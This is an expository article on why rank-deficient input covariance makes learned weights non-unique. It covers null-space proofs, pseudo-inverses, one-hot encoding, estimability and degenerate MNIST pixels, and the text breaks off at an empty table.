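# When different trained weights give identical predictions: rank-deficient input covariance and the non-uniqueness of learned parameters

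## Linear predictors, input covariance and identifiability

A linear predictor multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights so that these sums come close to a set of target values. The targets can determine a single setting of the weights only if the inputs vary in every direction. Otherwise, infinitely many settings give the same predictions on every input that occurs, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. Economists have worked on this problem since at least the 1930s. More recently, it has become relevant to neural networks, which contain many linear maps and whose weights researchers sometimes examine to learn what a network computes.

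### An example with two inputs

Draw a number t from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Let the input be x = t(1, 2), so that x₁ = t and x₂ = 2t, and let the target be y = 5t. A linear predictor with weights w = (w₁, w₂) outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁t + 2w₂t = (w₁ + 2w₂)t.

This equals 5t for every t exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (0, 2.5) all meet this condition. The solutions form a line in the plane of possible weights, and every point on it gives zero prediction error.

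Someone who sees only inputs from this distribution and the model's outputs could not tell which of these settings is in use, even though the settings treat the inputs differently. Under (5, 0) the second input has no effect on the output, and under (0, 2.5) the first has none. Under (−1, 3) a larger first input lowers the output if the second is held fixed.

### Covariance, rank and null space

In this two-input example, different weights give identical predictions because x₂ is always twice x₁. Nobody can spot such relations by eye among thousands of inputs, and the standard tool for finding them is the covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the inputs. Its other entries are the covariances, which are the average products of two inputs' deviations from their means. Both means are zero here, so each entry is just an average product. The average of x₁² is 1, that of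 x₁x₂ is 2 and that of x₂² is 4, so Σ has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4).

The second-moment matrix is the average of x times x-transpose, where x is the input written as a column vector. It equals the covariance exactly when the inputs have mean zero. The difference can matter because a coordinate that is always 1 has zero variance, but its weight still shifts every prediction by a constant.

Σ also gives the variance of the inputs in any direction v, since v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ has variance vᵀΣv. For v = (1, 2), the sum is t + 4t = 5t, which has variance 25. For v = (2, −1), the sum is 2t − 2t = 0 for every t, so its variance is zero.

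The *rank* of a matrix is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, any column that the remaining ones can produce by scaling and adding. The second column of Σ is twice the first, so its rank is 1. A d-by-d matrix with rank r below d is *rank-deficient*, or degenerate. The *null space* of Σ is the set of vectors v for which Σv = 0. Both rows of this equation reduce to v₁ + 2v₂ = 0, so the null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1). For a covariance matrix, the null space contains the directions in which the inputs never vary.

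The *range* of Σ is the set of all vectors Σv. Since Σv = (v₁ + 2v₂)(1, 2), the range is the line of multiples of (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the null space. The inputs lie on the same line. More generally, Finocchio and Krivobokova (2025) prove in *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* that mean-zero inputs fall in the range of their covariance matrix with probability one, whatever the matrix's rank. The *data subspace* is the span of the inputs that occur, which in this example is the same line.

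Any weight vector splits into a part in the data subspace and a part in the null space. The first part is the *projection* of w onto the data subspace, meaning the closest point to w that lies there. In the example it works out as ((w₁ + 2w₂)/5)(1, 2). For every perfect predictor the bracket w₁ + 2w₂ is 5, so every perfect predictor has the same projection, (1, 2). The remainder is the *null component*:

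- (1, 2) has no null component.
- (3, 1) = (1, 2) + (2, −1).
- (5, 0) = (1, 2) + 2(2, −1).

The dot product of an input t(1, 2) with any multiple of (2, −1) is zero, so the null component of the weights does not affect any prediction. A short proof extends this to any number of inputs.

Statisticians call this situation *perfect* or *exact multicollinearity*. Corlett (1990), in *Multicollinearity*, defines it as at least one exact linear relation among the columns of the data matrix, which has one row per observation and one column per variable. In the example, the relation x₂ = 2x₁ holds in every row. Corlett traces the term to a 1934 book by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems*. In the introduction, which Hendry and Morgan (2012) reprint, Frisch warns against putting too many variables into a regression.

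### Identifiability is not accuracy

Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call two parameter settings observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of observable data. A function of the parameters is identifiable if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent settings. For predictors, this means that a quantity is *identifiable*, relative to some stated inputs, if it is equal in any two models that make the same predictions on those inputs. In the example, w₁ + 2w₂ is identifiable, but the value of w₁, its sign, and which weight is larger are not.

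Dufour and Hsiao also give a test for weighted sums of the parameters. The sum c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ is identifiable if and only if c = (c₁, c₂) equals XᵀX times some vector, where X is the data matrix. In the example, XᵀX is a multiple of Σ, so c must be a multiple of (1, 2). The weight w₁ alone corresponds to c = (1, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, 2), so w₁ is not identifiable.

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines the identification region of a quantity as the set of its values that are compatible with what the analyst observes. For the pair (w₁, w₂), the region is the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the data rule out nearly all of the plane. For w₁ alone, the region is every real number, because setting w₂ = (5 − w₁)/2 gives perfect prediction for any w₁. Basse and Bojinov call such a quantity strongly non-identifiable, and the same argument applies to w₂.

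The example has no prediction error, even though its best weights are not unique. If x₁ and x₂ instead vary independently and the target is very noisy, the best weights are unique but the predictions are poor.

More data of the same kind will not help either. Each new example supplies the equation t(w₁ + 2w₂) = 5t, and dividing by t gives w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which the first example already supplied. Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, separated the problems that come from the variability of finite samples from "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject" (quoted in Basse and Bojinov). Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term, asks whether an analyst who knew the entire population from which the data come would know the parameter. If not, no estimator can converge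 on the true value.

More data does remove non-uniqueness that comes only from having too few examples. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ vary independently, but that only one example has arrived. One equation in two unknowns leaves a line of solutions, just as before, but a second example will almost surely reduce it to a point. *Identifiability in penalized function-on-function regression models* (2015), a paper on regressions whose inputs are whole curves, likewise states that a larger sample removes the problem only where the covariance had low rank because the sample was small. In the running example, the rank is 1 in the distribution itself, so more samples from it would not help. A different kind of input would settle the weights. For example, a single observation at (1, 0) with target 3 would force w₁ = 3, and hence w₂ = 1.

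Any loss computed from predictions and targets alone, such as squared or absolute error, has exactly the same value for (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), so switching between such losses cannot single out one of them. Lewbel describes other cases in which the choice of objective does cause the non-uniqueness. Suppose the goal is to find the mean of a variable W by choosing a number z to minimise the average of (W − |z|)². If the mean is 4, then z = 4 and z = −4 tie, even though the distribution of W determines its mean. A better objective would remove that tie.

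Choosing among these solutions requires something that constrains the weights directly. Dufour and Hsiao describe the usual approach in econometrics, which is to impose an "identifying restriction". Requiring w₂ = 0 yields (5, 0), and requiring w₁ = w₂ yields (5/3, 5/3). The analyst supplies the restriction and cannot test it with these data, because both solutions fit perfectly. Training algorithms also end up at a particular point on the line, which depends on the algorithm and its starting point.

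### Weights, functions and the inputs that occur

A model's parameters, here two stored numbers, are distinct from the function they compute, which maps inputs to outputs. Whether two parameter settings give the same function depends on which inputs are considered.

| Weights | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (−2, −4) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | −10 | 1 | 2 |
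| (3, 1) | 5 | −10 | 3 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | −10 | 5 | 0 |

The training distribution produces only inputs on a line, its *support*, which includes (1, 2) and (−2, −4). The three models are *equivalent on the support*, meaning that they agree on every input the distribution can produce. Their outputs differ at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs at those two points are w₁ and w₂, so anyone who can run the model on any input in the plane can recover the weights exactly. The weights are therefore identifiable from outputs on the whole plane but not from outputs on the support alone.

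The non-uniqueness of the weights does not matter if we only need predictions on inputs like those in the training data. *No-harm calibration for generalized Oaxaca-Blinder estimators* (2020), a paper about estimates built on regression predictions, addresses the issue in a short appendix. When the features are linearly dependent, least squares has uncountably many solutions, but they all give the same predictions at the data points. Picking one solution by a fixed rule is enough for the paper's proofs to hold.

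Non-unique weights are a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the coefficients. A regression coefficient ordinarily describes how the expected response changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, as Finocchio and Krivobokova explain. In the running example, x₁ never changes without x₂ changing too, so the data contain no instance of the change that w₁ is supposed to describe. Finocchio and Krivobokova consider a similar case with two perfectly correlated features of equal variance and true coefficients β₁ and β₂. Infinitely many coefficient vectors generate the same response, so they conclude that the coefficients are no longer interpretable. They instead project the coefficient vector onto the direction in which the two features vary. The projected vector is identifiable and gives each feature the weight (β₁ + β₂)/2.

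The same projection in the running example gives (1, 2). This is a fair summary of what the data determine, but it may not match the weights that generated the targets. The rule y = 3x₁ + x₂ would have produced identical data and the same projection.

Lewbel points out that the same failure usually arises even in regression with no assumed form. When one input is an exact function of another, we cannot learn from the data how the outcome depends on the two together. For example, on the line x₂ = 2x₁, the rule 5x₁ + (x₂ − 2x₁)² outputs 5t, like the three linear models, because the squared term is zero. At (1, 0) it outputs 9. Allowing more flexible models therefore adds to the set of perfect predictors. Lewbel gives the example of an experiment that nobody can run at a million degrees, so the outcome at that temperature remains unknown.

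### Reading the weights of a trained model

Suppose a trained model has weights (3, 1). It would output 3 at the input (1, 0), and its weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, as would those of any other perfect predictor. But these weights don't show that the first input matters three times as much as the second in the task, or that the training data determine an output of 3 at (1, 0), because a model with weights (1, 2) fits the same data just as well and would output 1 there.

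She can tell which inferences are safe because she knows Σ and has only two weights to consider. A neural network may have billions of weights, and nobody has listed the degenerate directions of the inputs to its hidden layers. This makes it harder to tell what someone can conclude from reading a trained network's weights.

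## Which weight changes leave every prediction unchanged

In the two-input example, adding any multiple of (2, −1) to the weights changed no prediction, and these multiples make up the null space of the covariance Σ. More generally, for mean-zero inputs with any number of coordinates, the weight changes that leave every prediction unchanged are exactly the vectors in the null space of Σ.

### The null-space proof

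Let x be a random input with d coordinates and mean zero, and let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be its covariance, where E[·] is the average over the input distribution. We add a vector v to arbitrary weights w.

1. The prediction moves from wᵀx to (w + v)ᵀx, which is a change of vᵀx.
2. The square of this change is (vᵀx)(xᵀv), because vᵀx and xᵀv are the same number.
3. Since v is fixed, the average squared change is E[(vᵀx)²] = vᵀE[xxᵀ]v = vᵀΣv.
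4. Suppose Σv = 0. Then the average squared change is zero. A square is never negative, so it can average zero only if it equals zero with probability one. The predictions therefore stay the same.
5. Suppose instead that the predictions stay the same, so that xᵀv = 0 with probability one. Then Σv = E[x(xᵀv)] = E[x · 0] = 0.

Two models whose predictions agree with probability one agree at every input in the support. If the difference between their predictions, vᵀx, were non-zero at a point of the support, it would also be non-zero at all nearby points, and the distribution produces those with positive probability. So two weight vectors are equivalent on the support if and only if their difference lies in the null space of Σ.

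In the running example, where Σ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), vᵀΣv is 0 for v = (2, −1) and 1 for v = (1, 0). The second value is 1 because raising w₁ alone by 1 shifts each prediction by t, and t² averages 1.

Neither w nor the target appears in vᵀΣv, so the weight changes that leave every prediction unchanged are the same for a trained model as for an untrained one, however well either fits. The formula also measures how much other weight changes affect the predictions, and its value is small when the inputs vary only slightly along v.

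The argument also holds for a finite dataset if we replace averages over the distribution with averages over the n rows of the data matrix X. The average squared change in the prediction is then the squared length of Xv divided by n, which is zero exactly when Xv = 0. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) describes the resulting sets of equivalent parameters as cosets, each formed by adding every vector in the null space of X to one parameter vector.

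The null space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of Σ. *Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets* (2026) describes the rank of a data matrix as the number of linearly independent measurements of the coefficients that the data provide. Each such measurement removes one dimension, so in the running example, one measurement of two weights leaves a line of possible weights.

### All the least-squares solutions

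Least squares chooses w to minimise the population loss L(w) = E[(y − wᵀx)²], where y is the target. Replacing w with w + v and multiplying out the square gives

L(w + v) = L(w) − 2vᵀ(E[xy] − Σw) + vᵀΣv.

If w satisfies Σw = E[xy], the term linear in v is zero, so L(w + v) = L(w) + vᵀΣv for every v. Since vᵀΣv is never negative, w is a minimiser. Since vᵀΣv is zero exactly when Σv = 0, the minimisers are exactly the vectors w + v with v in the null space of Σ.

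Finocchio and Krivobokova show that the *normal equation*, Σw = E[xy], has a solution even when Σ is rank-deficient. E[xy] is an average of inputs, each scaled by its y, so it lies in the range of Σ, as the inputs do. In the running example, Σw is a multiple of (1, 2) for every w, so the equation has a solution only if E[xy] is also a multiple of (1, 2), and E[xy] = E[t(1, 2) · 5t] = (5, 10).

A rank-deficient Σ has no inverse, so w = Σ⁻¹E[xy] is not available. The *pseudo-inverse* Σ⁺ takes its place. Any covariance matrix of rank r can be written as

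Σ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λᵣuᵣuᵣᵀ,

where u₁, …, uᵣ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and each λ is the positive variance of the inputs along its u. These are the eigenvectors and non-zero eigenvalues of Σ. The pseudo-inverse keeps the same vectors and inverts the variances:

Σ⁺ = (1/λ₁)u₁u₁ᵀ + … + (1/λᵣ)uᵣuᵣᵀ.

Rao (1973), in *On a Unified Theory of Estimation in Linear Models*, a set of lecture notes, gives this construction. Directions with zero variance do not appear in either sum, so nothing calls for a division by zero. The product ΣΣ⁺ is the projection onto the range of Σ. It leaves E[xy] alone, because E[xy] is already in the range, and so Σ⁺E[xy] solves the normal equation. The complete set of least-squares solutions is therefore

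Σ⁺E[xy] + v, for every v with Σv = 0.

The first term, Σ⁺E[xy], lies in the range of Σ, which is perpendicular to the null space. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the sum is the squared length of Σ⁺E[xy] plus that of v. The sum is shortest when v = 0, so Σ⁺E[xy] is the minimum-norm solution.

In the running example, the only non-zero eigenvalue of Σ is 5, with eigenvector (1, 2)/√5, so Σ⁺ = Σ/25. Multiplying Σ⁺ by (5, 10) gives (1, 2). The solutions are (1, 2) + s(2, −1) for any number s, which is again the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Adding mean-zero noise, independent of the inputs, to the targets would raise the lowest achievable loss, but E[xy] would still be (5, 10), so the solutions would be the same.

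The pseudo-inverse is one of many matrices that yield a solution. Rao defines a *generalised inverse* of Σ as any matrix G for which ΣGΣ = Σ, and GE[xy] always solves the normal equation. In this example, the matrix with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere is a generalised inverse and yields (5, 0). The matrix with ¼ in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere is another, and yields (0, 2.5). Two statistical packages that use different generalised inverses can therefore correctly report different coefficients for the same data.

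### Inputs with a non-zero mean

When the inputs have a nonzero mean μ, which weight changes leave every prediction unchanged depends on whether the model has an *intercept*, a constant b that it adds to every prediction. Neural network researchers call the intercept a bias.

Without an intercept, the average squared change in prediction is still E[(vᵀx)²], but this now equals vᵀMv, where M = E[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix. Since M = Σ + μμᵀ,

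vᵀMv = vᵀΣv + (vᵀμ)².

Both terms must be zero for the predictions to stay the same. The inputs must not vary along v, and the constant value vᵀμ that they take in that direction must also be zero.

With an intercept, suppose that v is added to the weights and c to the intercept. The average squared change is then

E[(vᵀx + c)²] = vᵀΣv + (vᵀμ + c)².

In a model with an intercept, adding any v in the null space of Σ to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, provided that the intercept changes by c = −vᵀμ. This cancels the constant shift that v would otherwise cause. So the weight changes that preserve predictions are those in the null space of the covariance if the model has an intercept, and of the second-moment matrix if it doesn't.

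An intercept matters when the first input of the running example is shifted by 1, because the inputs (t + 1, 2t) lie on a line that misses the origin. Adding (2, −1) to the weights raises every prediction by 2(t + 1) − 2t = 2. A model with an intercept can cancel this by lowering the intercept by 2. A model without one cannot, and its weights are unique because M, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), has full rank. If the inputs were instead shifted along their original line, say to (t + 1)(1, 2), M and Σ would have the same null space, and the same weight changes would leave every prediction unchanged with or without an intercept.

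A more common example is *one-hot* encoding, which represents each category by a list with a 1 in that category's position and 0s elsewhere. With three colours, red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). The coordinates always sum to one, so the inputs never vary along (1, 1, 1) and the covariance is rank-deficient. The second-moment matrix, however, is diagonal, because the product of two different coordinates is always zero. Its diagonal entries are the category frequencies, so it has full rank if every category occurs.

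A model without an intercept therefore has unique weights, and each weight is simply the prediction for its category. Adding an intercept introduces one free dimension, since raising all three weights by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 changes nothing. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, calls the balanced version of this model, with equally many observations in each category, the simplest and most familiar one with nonidentifiable parameters. He lists four least-squares solutions that correspond to common conventions, and derives the minimum-norm solution as a fifth. If the average targets for red, green and blue are 2, 5 and 8, and the three colours are equally common, the five solutions are:

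| Convention | Intercept | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept set to zero | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Intercept equals the overall mean | 5 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red's weight set to zero | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Blue's weight set to zero | 8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Shortest vector, counting the intercept | 3.75 | −1.75 | 1.25 | 4.25 |

The weights in every row give the same predictions: 2, 5 and 8. The weight for green is positive in three rows, zero in one and negative in another, so its sign depends on the convention, not the data. Green's weight differs from red's by 3 in every row.

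### Layers with several outputs, and networks

A layer with m outputs has a weight matrix W with m rows, each of which is a separate linear predictor. Adding a matrix V to W leaves all the outputs unchanged exactly when every row of V lies in the null space of Σ. Each row has d − r free dimensions and can change independently of the others, so the layer has m(d − r) free dimensions. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 512 outputs and an input covariance of rank 900 has 512,000 weights and 51,200 free dimensions. As before, these counts use the covariance if the inputs have mean zero or the layer has an intercept for each output, and the second-moment matrix otherwise.

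The result extends to any network whose first operation is such a layer. Such a network computes g(Wx), where g is everything after the multiplication by W. If Vx = 0 on every input that occurs, then (W + V)x = Wx, so the network's output doesn't change. A deep network therefore has at least m(d − r) free dimensions from its first layer alone, as long as the weights in that layer can vary separately.

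A weight change outside the null space always changes some of a linear predictor's predictions, but it may change none of a network's. One reason is that later operations can discard the change. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is below −1 on every example, a weight change that moves this input by less than 1 leaves the output at zero.

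The other reason is that changes in one layer can cancel changes in another. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a notebook page on the subject, collects several examples:

- Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, has no effect on the output.
- If a unit applies an odd function such as tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights also has no effect.
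- If two linear layers follow each other, multiplying the first by any invertible matrix R and the second by R⁻¹ leaves their product as it was.

These three redundancies hold on all possible inputs, so they would remain even if the inputs varied in every direction. Redundancies from the null space of Σ hold only on inputs like the training data. The null space therefore accounts for all the freedom in a linear predictor's weights, but only part of the freedom in a network's.

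### What remains identifiable

For a linear predictor with mean-zero inputs, a weighted sum cᵀw is identifiable if adding any null vector v of the input covariance Σ to w leaves the sum unchanged. Since cᵀ(w + v) = cᵀw + cᵀv, this requires c to be perpendicular to every such v. Because Σ is symmetric, the vectors perpendicular to its null space are exactly those in its range, so cᵀw is identifiable if and only if c = Σa for some vector a. This proves the population version of the test that Dufour and Hsiao give for a data matrix.

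The vector Σw determines all of these sums, because cᵀw = aᵀΣw when c = Σa. It is identifiable, since Σ(w + v) = Σw for any null vector v. Its entries are the covariances between each input and the model's output, because Σw = E[x(xᵀw)]. Two models with the same outputs must therefore have the same Σw, which makes it a candidate for what to read from a trained model in place of the weights. The projection of w onto the data subspace contains the same information, since multiplying Σw by Σ⁺ gives the projection and multiplying the projection by Σ gives Σw back.

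For the two weight settings (1, 2) and (3, 1), the quantities come out as follows.

| Quantity | w = (1, 2) | w = (3, 1) | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at t(1, 2) | 5t | 5t | Yes |
| Projection onto the data subspace | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Yes |
| Σw | (5, 10) | (5, 10) | Yes |
| cᵀw with c = (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| cᵀw with c = (1, 0), which is w₁ | 1 | 3 | No |
| cᵀw with c = (1, −1), which is w₁ − w₂ | −1 | 2 | No |
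| Null component | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | No |

Classical statistics identifies the same class of sums in a different way. It treats the data matrix X as fixed and assumes that the targets y are Xβ plus noise with mean zero, where β is the unknown vector of true coefficients. Alalouf and Styan (1979), in *Characterizations of Estimability in the General Linear Model*, call a set of linear combinations of β *estimable* if each is the expected value of some fixed linear combination of the targets, whatever β is. For a single combination cᵀβ, this means that some vector a makes aᵀXβ, the expected value of aᵀy, equal to cᵀβ for every β. This requires c = Xᵀa, so c must be a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the inputs in the data. Rao states this condition as a lemma, and *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, a chapter of the SAS statistical software manual, gives the same short derivation.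 Once a sample contains r linearly independent inputs, the rows of X span the range of Σ, and the classical condition matches the one above.

A rank-deficient problem can still leave some individual coefficients estimable. SAS works through a regression with an intercept and three inputs, in which x₃ = 2x₁ + 3x₂. Substituting for x₃ turns the prediction into

β₀ + (β₁ + 2β₃)x₁ + (β₂ + 3β₃)x₂.

If x₁ and x₂ are otherwise free to vary, the data determine the intercept β₀ and the two bracketed sums, but not β₁, β₂ or β₃. For the one-hot model with an intercept, SAS gives the rule that the data determine a combination of weights only if its coefficient on the intercept equals the sum of its coefficients on the categories. "Intercept plus green" satisfies this rule because 1 = 0 + 1 + 0, and "green minus red" does because 0 = −1 + 1 + 0. Green's weight alone does not, because its coefficient on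 the intercept is 0 and its coefficients on the categories sum to 1. The table of colours shows the same result in all three cases.

SAS's *Estimable Functions* notes that every generalised inverse gives the same estimate of an estimable sum. The three inverses tried earlier produced (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5), and β₁ + 2β₂ is 5 for each.

If a sum is not estimable, adding inputs to the model does not make it estimable. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), a paper on memory retrieval in AI systems, states this as part of a lemma about appending columns to the data matrix. In the running example, if a third input joins the first two, the change (2, −1, 0) still leaves every prediction unchanged because it does not alter the new weight. It does alter w₁, so w₁ remains unidentifiable whatever the third input is.

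A Bayesian analysis gives an answer for the null component, but it comes entirely from the prior, the distribution that the analyst assigns to the weights before seeing data. Christensen points out that the data do not change the conditional distribution of the null component given the projection. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ have independent standard normal priors. Then the coordinates of w along (1, 2) and (2, −1) are also independent. Observing noiseless data fixes the first coordinate, so that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The second, (2w₁ − w₂)/√5, has the same standard normal distribution after the data arrive as before, however many observations there are.

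## How real inputs come to be degenerate or nearly so

Real inputs can lose rank because some coordinates never change, some are exact linear functions of others, or the dataset has fewer examples than coordinates. Inputs also commonly vary in every direction, but so little in some directions that the data barely constrain the weights there.

### Coordinates that never change

MNIST is a standard image-classification dataset of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of these pixels are zero in every image, so the covariance has rank at most 719. A linear predictor can have any weights on those 65 pixels without changing its output on any MNIST image.

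The blank pixels result from how MNIST's creators prepared the images. They first scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box, according to a passage from the dataset's home page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, quoted in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018). They then moved the digit so that its centre of mass lay at the centre of the image, as the home page also says. A digit can therefore reach the edge of the image only if its centre of mass lies within about 6 pixels of the opposite side of its box. To mark a corner pixel, its centre of mass would have to be that far off-centre in the box both horizontally and vertically.

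Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, compare MNIST with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. MNIST has many more "dead" pixels, which vary in few or none of the training images. One of their networks, which classifies 95.7% of the digits correctly, has 20 units in its first hidden layer and so 784 × 20 = 15,680 weights there. The 65 blank pixels account for 1,300 of those weights, and replacing them with random numbers would not change any classification.

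If the images instead showed dark ink on white paper, with white stored as 1, the same 65 pixels would always be 1. Together they would add the sum of their weights to every prediction. In a model without an intercept, changes to these weights would therefore leave the predictions the same only if the changes summed to zero, which leaves 64 free dimensions.

### Redundant features and absent categories

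A covariance can also lose rank when every coordinate varies. Suppose a dataset lists each household's income, expenses and savings, where savings are income minus expenses. Adding 1 to the weight on income and subtracting 1 from the other two weights changes each prediction by income − expenses − savings, which is zero. Duplicated features have the same effect, even in different units. If one column gives the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, then F = 1.8C + 32. Adding 1.8 to the Celsius weight and subtracting 1 from the Fahrenheit weight lowers every prediction by 32, which can be offset by adding 32 to the intercept if the model has one.

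Checking the columns one at a time does not reveal such relations. The caret software package, for example, tests for nearly constant features by applying user-set thresholds to the percentage of distinct values in a column and to a ratio that is large when one value dominates. Both columns of the running example would pass, although one is exactly twice the other.

Absent categories are common in language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store a vector of weights, called an embedding, for each token in a fixed vocabulary. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix. A token that never occurs in training corresponds to an input coordinate that is always zero, so the training inputs do not constrain its embedding.

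*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains how such tokens end up in a vocabulary. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, separately from the model, using a smaller dataset, so some of its tokens may be rare or missing in the model's own training data. In *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, the researchers deliberately added dummy tokens with zero occurrences to the vocabulary and averaged their embeddings. They then searched for real tokens with similar embeddings, since these were probably undertrained too.

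The models in that experiment have *tied* embeddings, which means they use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. This makes an absent token's embedding less free, because a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Raising the absent token's score lowers the probabilities of the tokens that do occur, which changes the training loss. The embedding is completely free only if the model uses it just to read input.

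### Too few examples

Even if the inputs can vary in every direction, a sample of n examples in d dimensions is rank-deficient whenever n is less than d. Each example x contributes the matrix xxᵀ to the sample's second-moment matrix, and xxᵀ has rank at most 1 because its columns are all multiples of x. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the second-moment matrix has rank at most n, and at least d − n of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. *Maximum Entropy Analysis of the Spectral Functions in Lattice QCD* uses this argument to show that some eigenvalues in earlier work were zero rather than just small. Subtracting the sample mean from each example lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, because the centred examples sum to zero.

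*Eigenstructure inference for high-dimensional covariance with generalized shrinkage inverse-Wishart prior* (2025) uses a sample of 50 MNIST images of the digit 7. The sample covariance has rank at most 49, so at least 735 of its 784 eigenvalues are zero. The full training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026), so a shortage of examples does not explain its blank pixels.

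The table below compares two distributions in d = 784 dimensions, one whose inputs vary in every direction and one in which 65 coordinates are always zero. If the coordinates that vary are normally distributed with mean zero and a full-rank covariance, each new example adds one to the rank of the data until the examples span the data subspace. With n examples and a data subspace of dimension r, the weights of a linear predictor therefore have d minus the smaller of n and r free dimensions.

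| Examples | Free dimensions, population rank 784 | Free dimensions, population rank 719 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 734 | 734 |
| 500 | 284 | 284 |
| 719 | 65 | 65 |
| 784 | 0 | 65 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 65 |

The two columns are identical up to 719 examples, so an analyst cannot tell from the rank of a small sample whether more data would help. The analyst can collect more examples and see whether the rank keeps rising, or look for a reason it must stop, such as the definition of savings.

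Whether MNIST inputs are exactly degenerate or only nearly so depends on the distribution. If training draws repeatedly from the same 60,000 images, the 65 pixels are blank in the distribution itself. If the distribution covers every digit that someone might write, a sufficiently lopsided digit could mark one of those pixels, though this must be rare. If a given pixel were marked in 1 of every 23,000 independent images, the chance of finding it blank in all 70,000 training and test images would be less than 5%.

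The rank also depends on which digits a dataset contains. *Modularity Component Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (2015) reports 644 positive eigenvalues of XᵀX for a set of 1s, 5s and 7s from MNIST, but 623 for a set of 1s, 7s and 9s. The second set has the larger null space, so some weight changes that don't affect its predictions must alter predictions on the first set.

### Directions with little variance

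When the variance in some direction is small but not zero, the weights are unique, but the data may constrain them only weakly. Let u be a unit eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ. Moving the weights a distance c along u from the least-squares solution raises the expected squared error by (cu)ᵀΣ(cu) = λc². If λ is 0.0001, a move of length 10 raises it by only 0.01.

The same eigenvalue determines how precisely least squares can estimate the weights along u. If the targets contain independent noise with variance σ², the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. With many examples, XᵀX is close to nΣ, so the variance of the estimate along u is about σ²/(nλ). Halving λ doubles this variance unless the number of examples also doubles.

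To see this in the running example, add a small independent variation in the direction that was missing. The inputs become

x = t(1, 2) + s(2, −1),

where s has mean zero and variance ε. The eigenvalues of Σ are now 5, along (1, 2), and 5ε, along (2, −1). Σ has rank 2 for every positive ε, however small. If the target is still 5t plus noise, the best weights are exactly (1, 2), because s drops out of their predictions.

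The weights (3, 1), which used to fit equally well, now give predictions that differ by 5s, so their expected squared error is higher by 25ε. The formula λc² gives the same value, with λ = 5ε and c = √5, the distance between the two settings. The next table uses 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1.

| ε | Smaller eigenvalue | Extra squared error of (3, 1) | Standard deviation of the estimate along (2, −1) |
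|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000025 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No unique estimate |

With a thousand examples and ε = 0.0001, the standard deviation is 1.4, more than half the distance of about 2.2 between (1, 2) and (3, 1), so we cannot reliably tell the two apart. Ten thousand examples would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45, which is usually small enough to distinguish them, but at ε = 0 we cannot distinguish them with any number of examples.

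These imprecise weights do little harm to predictions. An estimation error along u with variance σ²/(nλ) raises the expected squared error by λ times that variance, or σ²/n, so every direction contributes the same amount to the error on new inputs from the same distribution. A model can therefore predict well while some of its weights are far from their best values. Gradient descent also learns slowly along these directions, so stopping it early leaves the weights close to their initial values along them.

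### Measured spectra

The *spectrum* of a covariance matrix is its list of eigenvalues. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from the data, computes the spectrum, and sorts the eigenvectors, or components, from most variance to least. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) used PCA to count how many components it takes to reach a given share of the total variance in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs with three colour values per pixel.

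| Dataset | Input coordinates | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
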